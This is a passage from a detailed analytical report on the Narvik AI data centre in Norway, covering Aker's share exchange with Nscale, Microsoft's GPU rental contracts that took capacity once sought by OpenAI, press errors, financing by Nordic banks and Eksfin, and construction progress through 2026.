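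The exchange raised Aker's stake in Nscale from 9.3% to 23.9%, counting all options and other rights to shares that Nscale had issued, and made it the largest shareholder. At the valuation of the round, $350 million buys only 2.4%, so at least 12 percentage points must have come from the half of Aker Nscale and the earn-out. Those points are worth about $1.8 billion at the same valuation. In July 2025, when Aker announced the project, it planned to put at least $125 million of equity into its half of the first phase. The gain is on paper, since it is based on what investors in a private company agreed to pay. The Microsoft contract must have contributed substantially to it, because the venture went from having land, power and a letter of intent in July to having $6.2 billion of contracted income by March.

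Aker mainly gave up a direct claim on that income. Before the exchange, it owned half of the Narvik project plus 9.3% of Nscale's half, for a total interest of nearly 55%. Afterwards, it had 23.9%. An equal partner can usually block decisions it dislikes, but Aker now has to persuade Nscale's other shareholders and directors. It has some influence over them because its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, is vice chair of Nscale's board. Kristian Røkke left the top job at Aker Nscale and became an adviser to Nscale on its work in Norway.

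In return Aker more than doubled its interest in everything else Nscale owns and no longer had to wait for a share sale that might never happen. Eriksen said the new structure was simpler and would let Aker take part fully in Nscale's expansion abroad. The structure also exposes Aker much more to Nscale's debts and delays in other countries. The old arrangement would have better suited an investor who wanted to own a data centre with a five-year Microsoft contract, but Aker was betting on a company that hoped to build many data centres.

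On 16 March Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, partly with new shares, and Aker (2026) expected this to reduce its stake in Nscale slightly, to 22.7%. A US lobbying registration signed in July 2026 gives 22.68% for Aker's holding company (Clerk of the House of Representatives, 2026). In the March notice about the purchase, four weeks before the second contract, Eriksen called Microsoft "already a key customer in Narvik".

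The exchange gave Nscale the other half of the project without using cash it needed for construction. It also left Nscale as the sole owner dealing with Microsoft and the banks. Nscale signed the April contract 18 days after the exchange was complete.

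## April 2026: Microsoft rents 30,000 more GPUs

On 14 April 2026 Nscale announced that it had expanded its agreement with Microsoft. Nscale would add more than 30,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs at the Narvik campus, and Microsoft would get the capacity in 2027. Nscale called the campus one of the largest onshore infrastructure projects in Norway, where the very largest projects are offshore oil and gas fields. It also wrote that it would manage the project alone after absorbing the joint venture with Aker, although Nordkraft holds 49% of the company that runs the data centre.

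Nscale did not give the price, the length of the contract or the month deliveries would start. It also did not say how many megawatts the new GPUs would use or whether Microsoft must pay for GPUs it leaves idle, and it did not mention OpenAI or Stargate. Aker, a listed company, had published more about the first contract. So little may have come out this time because Aker no longer owned half of the project by April and Nscale was still a private company.

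The $6.2 billion and the five-year term belong to the September 2025 contract. Nscale presented the new deal as an expansion of that contract, but neither company has published the new deal's term. EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that payments under Microsoft's deals with Nscale can run through December 2033. That date applies to all sites, so it doesn't show how long the new Narvik deal lasts.

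The price can only be estimated within a wide range. At the first contract's estimated $119,000 per GPU, 30,000 GPUs would cost Microsoft about $3.6 billion over five years. The real price is probably higher, because Rubin systems are newer and need about a third more power per GPU. Nscale's August 2026 contract with the AI company Anthropic, for capacity in West Virginia, gives a rough idea of how much higher. EconoTimes puts that contract at up to about $44.6 billion, and Fenstad gives its term as six years. Nscale had nearly 289,000 GPUs running or under contract, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, and 461,000 at the end of August. If Anthropic accounts for the whole increase, it is paying about $43,000 per GPU per year. At that rate, Microsoft would owe about $6.5 billion for five years at Narvik, more than the estimated price of its first order of 52,000 GPUs.

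### Did Microsoft "take over" the site?

Nscale did not mention OpenAI, so accounts of OpenAI's role come from other sources. According to Datacenter Forum's *Stargate Norway* (2026), Bloomberg Law reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that talks had ended without an agreement. Aker said on 8 May that Microsoft's contract had replaced OpenAI's letter of intent.

The two accounts are compatible, because a letter of intent need not lead to a contract. Aker adds that a letter existed, and it is the stronger source on that point. It made the statement under its own name in a regulated report, it had co-owned the project until late March, and its chief executive sits on Nscale's board. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, but their account of the talks is close to that of CNBC's source, who said, according to Quartz, that Nscale and OpenAI failed to agree on terms and Microsoft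 then stepped in.

Aker's word "replacing" is less specific about the order of events, and would also fit if Microsoft made a better offer while OpenAI was still negotiating. Microsoft was interested before April, since Nscale was already planning Vera Rubin systems for it in Norway on 16 March. Aker also listed the Narvik contract among its key events for the first quarter, which ended on 31 March, although it marked another item in the list as falling after the quarter's end. Nscale was a party to the contract, so its signing date of 14 April is more reliable, but the companies may have agreed on the main terms in March.

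The headlines went further than either account. Bloomberg wrote in its headline that Microsoft "takes over" the data centre from OpenAI, and Knobloch's headline, *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*, described the site as OpenAI's. OpenAI never owned or rented any of the campus. Microsoft, which had been a customer there since September 2025, does not own it either. It took over the capacity that Nscale and Aker had hoped to sell to OpenAI, probably about half of the campus. The text under Bloomberg's headline accurately describes Microsoft as renting capacity at a site originally meant for OpenAI.

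w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* has a different problem in its title. There was no final deal to pull out of, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Nscale ended the talks. In Britain, OpenAI itself had announced a pause a few days earlier. It did not announce one in Norway. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* wrote that OpenAI "was to purchase" about half of the capacity, which sounds like a settled plan. CNBC's source had said only that OpenAI wanted to lease that much.

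In July 2025 Bloomberg called OpenAI an anchor customer, perhaps because of the letter of intent or a promise to sign one. If so, Bloomberg had the fact right but gave it too much weight.

### OpenAI's comments

OpenAI disputed that it had left Norway. In a statement to ITPro and CNBC, a spokesperson said, "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway." The spokesperson called Microsoft "an important partner in our network" and said that OpenAI would "work with them to access compute in Norway", as it already did in other parts of the world. According to w.media, the spokesperson would not tell CNBC how much capacity the talks had covered, but pointed to OpenAI's existing commitment to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

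Datacenter Forum reported a second, different comment, in which a spokesperson said that OpenAI "continues to explore an agreement for capacity in Norway" and was working with a number of partners on its infrastructure. If this meant an agreement with Microsoft, the two comments are consistent, and OpenAI had not finished arranging its access. If it meant a direct contract with Nscale, OpenAI would have needed capacity beyond the first 230 MW, because Aker told investors in May that these were fully contracted.

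In either case, "moving ahead with our plans" is a generous description. The 2025 plan was for OpenAI to be an initial customer of a site named after its own Stargate programme. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI would be a customer of Microsoft, which rents the machines and would decide which of its users get them. OpenAI gave no quantity or date, and it mentioned Norway but not Narvik. Jon Tinter's statement for Microsoft was about customers across Europe and did not mention OpenAI. OpenAI's models may run on the 30,000 Rubin GPUs, but neither company has promised this.

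### What Microsoft is renting

Bloomberg wrote in its first sentence that Microsoft was renting data centre capacity and in its second, more precisely, that it was renting chips. As far as the public documents show, this deal, like the first, is for working GPUs and not for the campus itself. Nscale wrote of delivering "high-performance AI compute capacity" and did not mention a lease of the building or the land.

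Nscale and Microsoft's letter of intent for the West Virginia site provides for a period of computing services "alongside a long-term data centre lease structure", according to AAP. Such a lease could let Microsoft keep using the building after the first generation of GPUs wears out. There is no sign that Microsoft has a similar right at Narvik, so its claim on the campus probably ends with its contracts, unless it renews them.

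Nscale's borrowing also suggests that it owns the hardware. In February 2026 it signed a $1.4 billion loan "backed by GPUs" to pay for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain (Nscale, 2026). Lenders normally accept equipment as security only from a borrower that owns it or is about to buy it. The loan predates the April contract and Nscale did not name Narvik, so this is evidence of how Nscale usually works rather than of who will own these particular GPUs. Nscale's later share filing also suggests ownership, because EconoTimes reports that revenue from its customer agreements depends on Nscale first acquiring and installing the infrastructure.

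The contract is not public. It could contain an option to buy the GPUs or extend the term, and either would change what Microsoft has obtained.

### 82,000 GPUs on 230 MW

Microsoft's two Narvik contracts cover about 82,000 GPUs, including the 52,000 GB300s that Nscale announced in 2025 and the 30,000 Rubins. If they take up the full 230 MW, the average is 2.8 kW per GPU. This is between the 2.2 to 2.3 kW typical of Nscale's larger GB300 sites and the 3.0 to 3.1 kW of its Rubin projects, as expected for a campus with both.

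The sum assumes the new GPUs are in addition to the first order. The table compares this with two other possibilities, using the same rates per GPU and assuming the first order takes up about half of the campus.

| What Microsoft has ordered | GPUs | Power they need | kW per GPU if they fill 230 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders as announced | 82,000 | 205 to 215 MW | 2.8 |
| Only the April order, replacing the first | 30,000 | 90 to 95 MW | 7.7 |
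| Both orders, with the first switched to Rubin on the same power | about 68,000 | 205 to 210 MW | 3.4 |

The second row is very unlikely. Rubin systems need far less than 7.7 kW per GPU, so Aker could have called the campus fully contracted only if Microsoft were paying for a lot of empty space.

A switch to Rubin is harder to rule out. The Next Web counts nearly 289,000 GPUs as active or contracted in August, of which 194,000 were Rubins, leaving about 95,000 of other kinds for all of Nscale's customers. In October 2025 Nscale had announced 191,600 GB300s for Microsoft alone, so at least 96,000 of those must have become Rubin orders or dropped out of the count. Narvik may not be affected, since Texas and Loughton had 127,000 GB300s between them and Nscale now plans a mixture of GB300 and Rubin systems in Texas. But for Narvik to have kept all 52,000 of its GB300s, those two sites must have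 given up about three quarters of theirs. The 82,000 is therefore a sum of announcements, and Nscale may install fewer.

In the first case, the two orders leave 15 to 25 MW of the campus's power unused. The 2026 order is for "more than 30,000" GPUs, so additional GPUs could use some of this; 20 MW is enough for about 6,500 more Rubin GPUs. A data centre also needs some spare capacity, and "fully contracted" may refer to the power Microsoft has reserved rather than what its machines will draw.

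The 30,000 new GPUs add to Microsoft's first order, but they are probably included in the 100,000 that Nscale promised for Europe in March. Nscale wrote in April that the deal built on its "previously announced" Rubin rollout, and Converge Digest described the Narvik GPUs as part of that total.

### Which half of the campus?

The 30,000 Rubin GPUs most likely occupy the part of the campus that OpenAI had wanted. If that part is exactly half the campus, or 115 MW, each GPU would have 3.8 kW, more than it should need.

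The two orders match the grid allocation more closely. The first needs 115 to 120 MW, which fits within the 130 MW that the joint venture had in December 2025, and the second needs 90 to 95 MW, which fits within the remaining 100 MW. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the April contract depended on Nscale obtaining that 100 MW.

It is unclear which buildings will hold the GPUs. Fenstad reports that the contractor Hent will put up three with a combined capacity of 100 MW and finish them in 2027, but does not say whose GPUs will go where. The three buildings could not hold both orders. It is also unclear which order was financed first. Nscale linked its $790 million loan in May to a "recently signed agreement", evidently the April contract, although Microsoft's GB300s were due earlier and one would expect Nscale to finance those first. The banks may have wanted to see both contracts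 before lending for either.

### Other errors in the coverage

Some coverage of the deal misread Nscale's announcement. Converge Digest wrote that the site's total capacity "reaches 230 MW", suggesting that the April deal had enlarged it. The July 2025 plan already included the 230 MW, and Microsoft rented more of the same campus. The same article described the Vera Rubin systems as combining Rubin with Grace Blackwell. Those are separate generations, which Nscale had listed together in March as products it would offer in 2027. BeBeez's *Microsoft contracts 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs from Nscale* (2026), a repost of a DCD article, still described the joint venture as the site's developer more than two weeks after Aker had exchanged its half for shares.

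The most persistent error concerns the customer. On 2 September, Fenstad named OpenAI as the customer at Kvandal, and the photo caption described OpenAI as building the data centre with Nscale and Aker, though OpenAI was never one of the builders. Two days later, The Next Web (2026) correctly named Microsoft as the customer at Narvik. By 5 November, digi.no, the Norwegian technology site that had published Fenstad's article, was describing the data centre as a collaboration with Microsoft, "among others", in a caption in Seglsten's article.

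## Why OpenAI did not sign and Microsoft did

Neither OpenAI nor Nscale has fully explained why they failed to agree on Narvik. OpenAI has given one reason specific to Norway: it can get computing there through Microsoft's cloud, using money it has already promised to Microsoft. That reason and Microsoft's own shortage of capacity explain more of what happened than a spending cut or energy costs do. Lenders' preference for Microsoft may also have mattered, but the evidence is indirect.

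### OpenAI's spending plans

Some coverage treated Narvik as part of a general retreat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that OpenAI went from promising $1.4 trillion in infrastructure to forecasting about $600 billion. If both figures measured the same thing, OpenAI would have cut its plans by more than half within months, and Narvik might easily have been among the cuts.

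The $1.4 trillion and the $600 billion measure different things. The $1.4 trillion is the value of the 30 gigawatts of infrastructure that Altman wanted to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO*. That is about $47 million per megawatt, close to the $50 million per megawatt that Aker and Nscale expected to spend on the first phase at Narvik, so the $1.4 trillion looks like a construction cost. The $600 billion is the figure OpenAI gave investors in February 2026 for its own spending on computing up to 2030. OpenAI mostly rents data centres and pays over the years after they open, so the $600 billion would leave out much of the rent on one finished in 2029.

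The two figures also cover different periods. The Statesman's *Why OpenAI is losing billions while planning the world’s biggest IPO* spreads the $1.4 trillion over eight years. If those years are 2026 to 2033, and spending starts small and grows by the same amount each year, the first five years would account for 15/36 of the total, or about $580 billion. The real schedule may be different, but both figures could be right without any cut.

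It is also unclear what the $600 billion includes. Techzine calls it total compute spending, while Capacity's *OpenAI's IPO is the largest compute procurement vehicle in corporate history* says it excludes computing OpenAI had already contracted for. The difference is large, because OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March, most of them for computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Techzine's reading seems more likely, because when OpenAI raised the figure in July, reports again described it as the company's projected compute spending.

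OpenAI seems to have been more careful with money that spring. In March it dropped an expansion in Texas, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) described it as reining in its spending plans before a share listing. But half of Narvik would have been a small expense. At the price Microsoft pays under its first contract, 50,000 GB300s would cost about $6 billion over five years, or 1% of $600 billion. Quartz reports that OpenAI had also just raised $122 billion from investors. It could have afforded the contract, though it may have turned it down to show future shareholders discipline.

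### Energy costs and regulation

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, five days before Nscale announced the Microsoft deal. It had presented the project with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025, with plans for 8,000 GPUs in north-east England and up to 31,000 later. OpenAI said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) explains that the obstacles were industrial electricity prices and British rules on AI and copyright. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have been behind the decision.

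OpenAI would not tell ITPro whether similar considerations applied in Norway. Energy costs were almost certainly not a factor. Altman had named "clean, affordable energy" as one of Narvik's attractions, and electricity is a small part of the cost of computing there. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one GPU costs about $600 a year, or 2.5% of the rent under Microsoft's first contract. At 20 cents it would cost $4,000, or 17% of the rent, so expensive power could well spoil a British project while hardly mattering at Narvik.

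Regulation is harder to rule out, because OpenAI has not named a Norwegian rule that it objects to. However, OpenAI says it still plans to use computing in Norway, through Microsoft. If that computing is at Narvik, it comes under the same laws and uses the same electricity whichever company rents the GPUs. A direct customer with a five-year contract would still be bound by it if Norwegian rules or power prices changed for the worse, while a customer of Microsoft's cloud might be able to move its work elsewhere. That risk could have made a direct contract somewhat less attractive, but there is no sign that it decided the matter.

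Nscale was also the supplier for both projects. OpenAI may have had doubts about the company, although none of the reports on the failed talks mentions any. Other large customers were willing to rent from Nscale, including Microsoft at Narvik and, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by ITPro, Google in London.

### Getting the computing through Azure

On 28 October 2025, three months after the Stargate Norway announcement, OpenAI (2025) published the terms of a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. This made OpenAI freer to sign with a company like Nscale, but it had less reason to do so because it had promised Microsoft so much money.

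According to Quartz, OpenAI said in April that it would get the Norwegian computing through Microsoft because this made better use of the funds it had already committed to Azure. Techzine, also citing CNBC, reports that a spokesperson called this route financially more attractive. This is the only explanation on the list that comes from one of the companies and refers to Norway.

Renting half of Narvik from Nscale would have cost OpenAI about $6 billion on top of the $250 billion it has promised to spend on Azure. If it rents Norwegian computing from Microsoft instead, the payments would presumably count towards the $250 billion. How much this saves depends on how much computing OpenAI needs. If it would struggle to use everything it has promised to buy from Azure, the Nscale contract would have been $6 billion of extra cost. If it needs more than $250 billion of Azure services anyway, getting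 the Norwegian computing through Microsoft only uses up the commitment sooner. Microsoft will also normally charge more for the GPUs than it pays Nscale. OpenAI's main benefit may therefore be avoiding another large fixed payment in the next few years.

OpenAI gave this explanation after the talks had failed, when it had an interest in presenting the result as its own choice. And if CNBC's source is right that Microsoft stepped in after the talks failed, Azure may have been OpenAI's fallback rather than its reason for leaving. Those roles are hard to separate, though, because a buyer with a good fallback can hold out for better terms.

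In April, OpenAI was still discussing the Norwegian capacity with Microsoft, according to Digital Today. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced another change to the partnership, without mentioning Norway. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider.

### Would lenders have preferred Microsoft?

Nscale's borrowing depends on its customer's credit, so a lender has to judge whether that customer will still be paying in five years. The main credit rating agencies have long given Microsoft their highest rating. OpenAI is much harder to judge. It takes in about $2 billion a month, but PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) counts more than $1.15 trillion of commitments to seven suppliers, including Oracle. The report puts the payments to Oracle at $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI's own projected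 net revenue for that year.

When a data centre's customer might stop paying, lenders protect themselves by charging more interest, lending a smaller share of the cost, or asking a financially stronger company for a guarantee.

A small rise in interest rates can hurt a project like Narvik because the margin is thin. The table assumes that Nscale borrows three quarters of the $115,000 per GPU implied by the July 2025 cost estimate and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments. The rent is the $23,800 per GPU per year from Microsoft's first contract. The interest rates are illustrative.

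| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment per GPU | Left from the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $20,500 | $3,300 |
| 8% | $21,600 | $2,200 |
| 10% | $22,800 | $1,000 |
| 12% | $23,900 | –$100 |

Electricity takes about $600 of what is left after the loan payment, and Nscale still has to pay staff and recover its own investment. Raising the interest rate from 6% to 10% increases the loan payment by only 11%, but that increase takes about two thirds of the remaining money. To make up for it, Nscale would have to charge the riskier customer nearly $2,300 more per GPU per year, or about 10% more rent. OpenAI and Nscale could easily have disagreed over a difference like that, although nobody has reported that they did.

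The share of the cost that lenders will finance also matters. Half of the campus would cost about $5.75 billion at the July 2025 estimate. If lenders covered 60% of that instead of 75%, Nscale and its partners would have to find about $860 million more, roughly 26 times Nscale's 2025 revenue.

Some later events fit this explanation. Five lenders committed $790 million to Narvik within weeks of Microsoft's second contract. In August, Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of an OpenAI project in Ohio with up to $105 billion, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle. OpenAI would probably not need support on that scale if its own promise to pay satisfied everyone involved. However, Nvidia also wants to sell chips, so its backing doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's credit is weak.

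Other deals suggest that credit was not an absolute barrier. PitchBook lists $22.4 billion of commitments from OpenAI to CoreWeave, a larger neocloud. In August 2026, Nscale itself took on as a customer Anthropic, which also lacks Microsoft's credit history. Nscale may have been less able to take such a risk in April, when it was smaller and had less contracted income.

If OpenAI rents Norwegian computing through Azure, Microsoft rather than Nscale bears the risk that OpenAI cannot pay. Nscale could have been ruined if a single large customer failed to pay. Microsoft was already heavily exposed to OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) told investors on 28 January that it had $625 billion of contracted revenue still to come from business customers, and that about 45% of this, or some $280 billion, was from OpenAI. When an analyst from the investment bank Jefferies asked how durable that part was, Amy Hood,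 Microsoft's chief financial officer, stressed the size and variety of the other 55% and called OpenAI a great partner. A few billion dollars' worth of Norwegian GPUs adds little to this exposure, and Microsoft could use them for other customers if it had to.

### Microsoft's shortage of capacity

Microsoft had been telling investors for months that it could not meet demand, and it kept pushing back the date when it expected to catch up. On 29 October 2025 it expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of its fiscal year, in June 2026. In January it reported that demand still exceeded supply, although it had added nearly a gigawatt of capacity in three months. On 29 April, two weeks after the Narvik deal, Hood told investors, "we expect to remain constrained at least through 2026" (Microsoft's earnings call). By late July she had stopped estimating when the shortage might ease,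 according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

Microsoft's shortage was probably real. Companies have reasons to tell shareholders that customers want more than they can supply, but Microsoft also spent $31.9 billion on capital expenditure in the first three months of 2026. The shortage does not fit the timing at Narvik perfectly, because the Rubin GPUs are for 2027 and in April Microsoft was only firm about a shortage through 2026. Microsoft must have expected demand to keep growing when it ordered so much for the following year.

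The 30,000 GPUs ordered at Narvik need only about a tenth of the power capacity that Microsoft added in the last quarter of 2025. The order would still have suited Microsoft well, because it provided European capacity from a supplier the company already had a contract with at the site. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in January that customers increasingly cared about sovereignty and keeping data in their own region.

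Microsoft also had more than one use for the chips. Hood said in January that it first set aside GPUs for its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, and for research, and that Azure customers got the rest. OpenAI is a very large Azure customer, so its purchases probably contributed to Microsoft's shortage, and therefore to Microsoft's need for the half of the campus that OpenAI did not rent.

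The shortage explains why Microsoft wanted the GPUs, but not why OpenAI let them go, since OpenAI needed computing too. Even with the shortage, Microsoft did not accept capacity on just any terms. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) reports that Microsoft later pulled out of Loughton after several delays.

### The Texas precedent

Eighteen days before the Narvik announcement, Microsoft had taken on a project that OpenAI did not want. On 27 March 2026 the developer Crusoe said it would build two data centres for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas, next to Stargate's flagship campus, which it was building for OpenAI and Oracle. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Crusoe had finished two buildings on that campus and was working on six more. Microsoft's two would bring the total to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts.

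OpenAI had announced earlier in March that it would not expand at Abilene. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered it but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He added that OpenAI was developing more than half a dozen other sites in the United States.

In both Narvik and Texas, Microsoft took capacity that a developer had once expected OpenAI to use, within weeks of OpenAI's plans falling through or becoming doubtful. Each developer had land, power and a construction plan but needed another customer quickly, and Microsoft was an obvious candidate. Nscale was not involved in Texas, which makes it less likely that Nscale was the only reason for OpenAI's withdrawals.

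OpenAI was already a major user at Abilene, Texas, and stayed there, but it never had any capacity at Narvik. It openly said that it had decided against the Texas expansion, but insisted that its plans in Norway were going ahead. Katti did not say that OpenAI would get the Texas capacity back through Azure, so OpenAI's explanation for Norway does not obviously apply to Texas.

The Texas deal is also much bigger and is not a simple handover. Microsoft's project includes a 900 MW on-site power plant, compared with the roughly 115 MW that OpenAI had wanted at Narvik. W.Media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026) describes Microsoft as stepping in after OpenAI and Oracle reportedly scrapped their expansion, but Crusoe, quoted by CoStar, calls Microsoft's site "a new, dedicated AI factory campus". Its design or power supply may therefore differ from those of the expansion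 OpenAI rejected, whereas the planned campus at Narvik stayed the same.

### OpenAI's later deals

OpenAI's spending plans grew over the following months, so it does not seem to have been making a general retreat. In July it raised its projected spending on computing up to 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that an investor presentation from the same month puts the figure at $856 billion. The two July figures may cover different periods or kinds of spending, but both are well above February's $600 billion.

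Also in July, OpenAI announced Camellia, a data centre project in Effingham County, Georgia. Georgia Power is contracted to supply 3.2 gigawatts between 2028 and 2032, and the project may cost more than $30 billion (TMTPost, *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*). In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). This is evidently the Ohio project that Nvidia is backing. Deccan Chronicle puts OpenAI's share at up to roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, with the first 800 megawatts expected by 2028.

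Even that first 800 MW is about seven times what OpenAI had wanted at Narvik, and the full 8 GW is about 70 times. This fits Katti's remark about putting capacity in other locations. OpenAI may have preferred a few very large American campuses to a small one in Norway, which would have needed its own contract, staff and network connections for relatively little computing. Nscale planned to have the Narvik GPUs running in 2027, so OpenAI did not choose Georgia and Ohio to get computing sooner.

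We also cannot tell from the July figures what OpenAI believed in early April. It may have been cautious in the spring, with a share listing ahead, and become more confident by the summer. In that case, it could have lost the Narvik contract through temporary caution, even though its long-term plans were growing.

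## May to December 2026: paying for, building and powering the campus

Five lenders committed $790 million to the Narvik data centre on 11 May 2026, four weeks after Nscale announced the second Microsoft contract. The lenders are the commercial banks ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB, and Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export credit agency. The agreement also allows for another $790 million, which the lenders have not committed and Nscale would use to add 115 MW.

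A lender that has committed money must pay it out when the borrower asks, as long as the borrower meets the conditions in the agreement. These often include permits, progress on construction and a customer contract that is still in force. The uncommitted part, which bankers call an accordion, only sets out how the loan could grow. Nscale would have to ask for the money, and each lender could refuse. The accordion may spare Nscale from negotiating a new loan, but Nscale can't count on the full $1.58 billion. The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026) reports that Nscale did not disclose the loan's length or price, or say when it might use the accordion.

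Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale, gives more detail in *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). The committed money consists of a $725 million term loan and a $65 million revolving facility, which Nscale can draw, repay and draw again. Latham calls the package a "senior secured project financing", which means that the lenders have first claim on the assets Nscale has pledged and rely mainly on Microsoft's payments for this one project.

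The committed loan is for a 108 MW data centre, slightly less than half of a site that Aker already describes as fully contracted. The accordion would add 115 MW, bringing the total to 223 MW, nearly the whole campus.

### Buildings or GPUs?

The loan probably pays for buildings, power equipment and cooling, not GPUs. Latham writes only that the data centre is "designed to house" GPUs, so the better evidence is the size of the loan, which is $7.3 million per megawatt, or about 68 million kroner. *Etablering av datasenter*, an undated Norwegian government guide on regjeringen.no, puts the cost of a data centre without its servers at 100 to 150 million kroner per megawatt. The loan would cover 45% to 68% of that, a plausible share for lenders to finance. It would cover only 15% of Aker and Nscale's July 2025 estimate of $50 million per megawatt, which must have included GPUs.

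Nscale seems to borrow for GPUs separately. Its $1.4 billion loan from February was for GPU clusters in Norway and three other countries, and even all of it would not be enough for Narvik. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, estimates a capital cost of $3.5 billion for 92 MW of computing equipment and the buildings around it. At the government's cost per megawatt, 108 MW of buildings would account for $1.2 to $1.7 billion of that, leaving around $2 billion for the equipment in roughly half of the campus. Nscale would have to cover much of the equipment cost with other loans, its own capital or advance payments from Microsoft.

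### Why a state export agency is lending

Export credit agencies mostly help foreign customers buy a country's goods, by lending to them or guaranteeing their loans. Eksfin also finances investments in Norway that should lead to exports. Although the data centre is in Norway and has a British owner, the computing that Microsoft rents there and resells across Europe can count as an exported service. The Next Web interprets Eksfin's role as state support for data centres that use Norwegian power and labour.

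Eksfin had already given a guarantee to another data centre, Lefdal Mine, in 2023, according to a link in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026), a commentary on the technology site digi.no. The trade ministry sets the rules on what Eksfin may finance. A new version, *Regelverk for Eksportfinansiering Norge (Eksfin) sine ordninger* (Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet, 2026), took effect on 12 June, a month after the Narvik commitment.

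Nscale did not say how much of the $790 million comes from Eksfin, or whether the agency is lending money itself or guaranteeing part of the banks' loans. Either way, the Norwegian state shares the risk that Nscale does not finish the project or that Microsoft leaves.

### HENT's three buildings

HENT, a Norwegian contractor, has orders for three buildings at Kvandal with a combined capacity of 100 MW. Its listed parent company, Sentia (2025), announced the first order on 23 December 2025. HENT would design, construct and equip a 25 MW building for Aker Nscale. It had already started work and was due to finish in 2026.

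The other two buildings have 75 MW between them. In June 2026 HENT received a limited notice to proceed, which lets a contractor begin planning and early work before the parties have agreed on everything. Sentia (2026) hoped to sign the full contract that month, but HENT did not sign until the start of September. HENT will do the civil, structural and architectural work on both, roughly the groundworks and the buildings themselves. Other firms will presumably install most of the electrical and cooling equipment, so the buildings could be complete some time before they can run any GPUs. In its September notice, Sentia (2026) expected the project to finish during 2027 and gave no separate date for the 25 MW building.

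HENT's 100 MW is 43% of the 230 MW that Nscale has announced. The share is higher if HENT's figure covers only the computing equipment, as data centre capacities often do. At the ratio given in the site's licence application, 230 MW from the grid supports about 177 MW of computing, so HENT would be building 56% of the campus. Its three buildings would then draw 130 MW from the grid, the amount the joint venture had been allotted when HENT signed its first contract.

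HENT may not be the only builder, however. Epoch AI, which tracks the site on satellite images, dates the start of the first building to August 2025, almost four months before HENT announced even an initial agreement. By the end of May 2026, cooling equipment was being installed on three buildings, when HENT had an order for only one. Unless Epoch AI is counting sections of one building separately, at least two of the three are probably someone else's work, and HENT's 75 MW is in addition to their capacity.

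That would also explain why the banks lent for 108 MW in May, before HENT had a contract for most of its 100 MW. If the two figures are for different buildings, they add up to 208 MW, about the amount needed for Microsoft's two orders. But HENT's 25 MW building could be part of the 108 MW, and the figures may not measure the same thing.

### Were any GPUs running by December 2026?

The Narvik campus was probably not yet operating on 5 July 2026. The most direct evidence is a satellite image from that day, in which Epoch AI saw construction equipment all over the site and judged that no building was operating. The cooling on one building looked complete, but workers were still installing its backup generators.

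The companies' statements since then point to a start in 2027. w.media's *Vattenfall and Nscale sign renewable power deal for Norway AI data center* (2026) says operations will start that year, and the electricity contract it describes also begins in 2027, according to Blackridge Research. A photo caption in Valle's *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (2026) also says the first data centre at Narvik will be ready in 2027. In October, *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026), an article from the public broadcaster NRK, listed Narvik among Norwegian projects with delays, technical trouble, power problems or demands from the authorities, but did not say which applied there. Nscale had only about 25,000 GPUs running across all its sites at the end of August, EconoTimes reports.

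Epoch AI is more optimistic. In August it projected that two buildings would be fully operational by the end of 2026, with computing power equal to 265,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit. That is 8.8 H100s for each of 30,000 GPUs, which is about right for Rubin chips at 8-bit precision. So Epoch AI seems to have modelled Microsoft's April 2026 order, which Nscale never planned to deliver before 2027. A small batch of GB300s could still have started up unannounced in late autumn, but 92 MW of Rubin systems by New Year is very unlikely.

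| Target | When announced | Position in early December 2026 |
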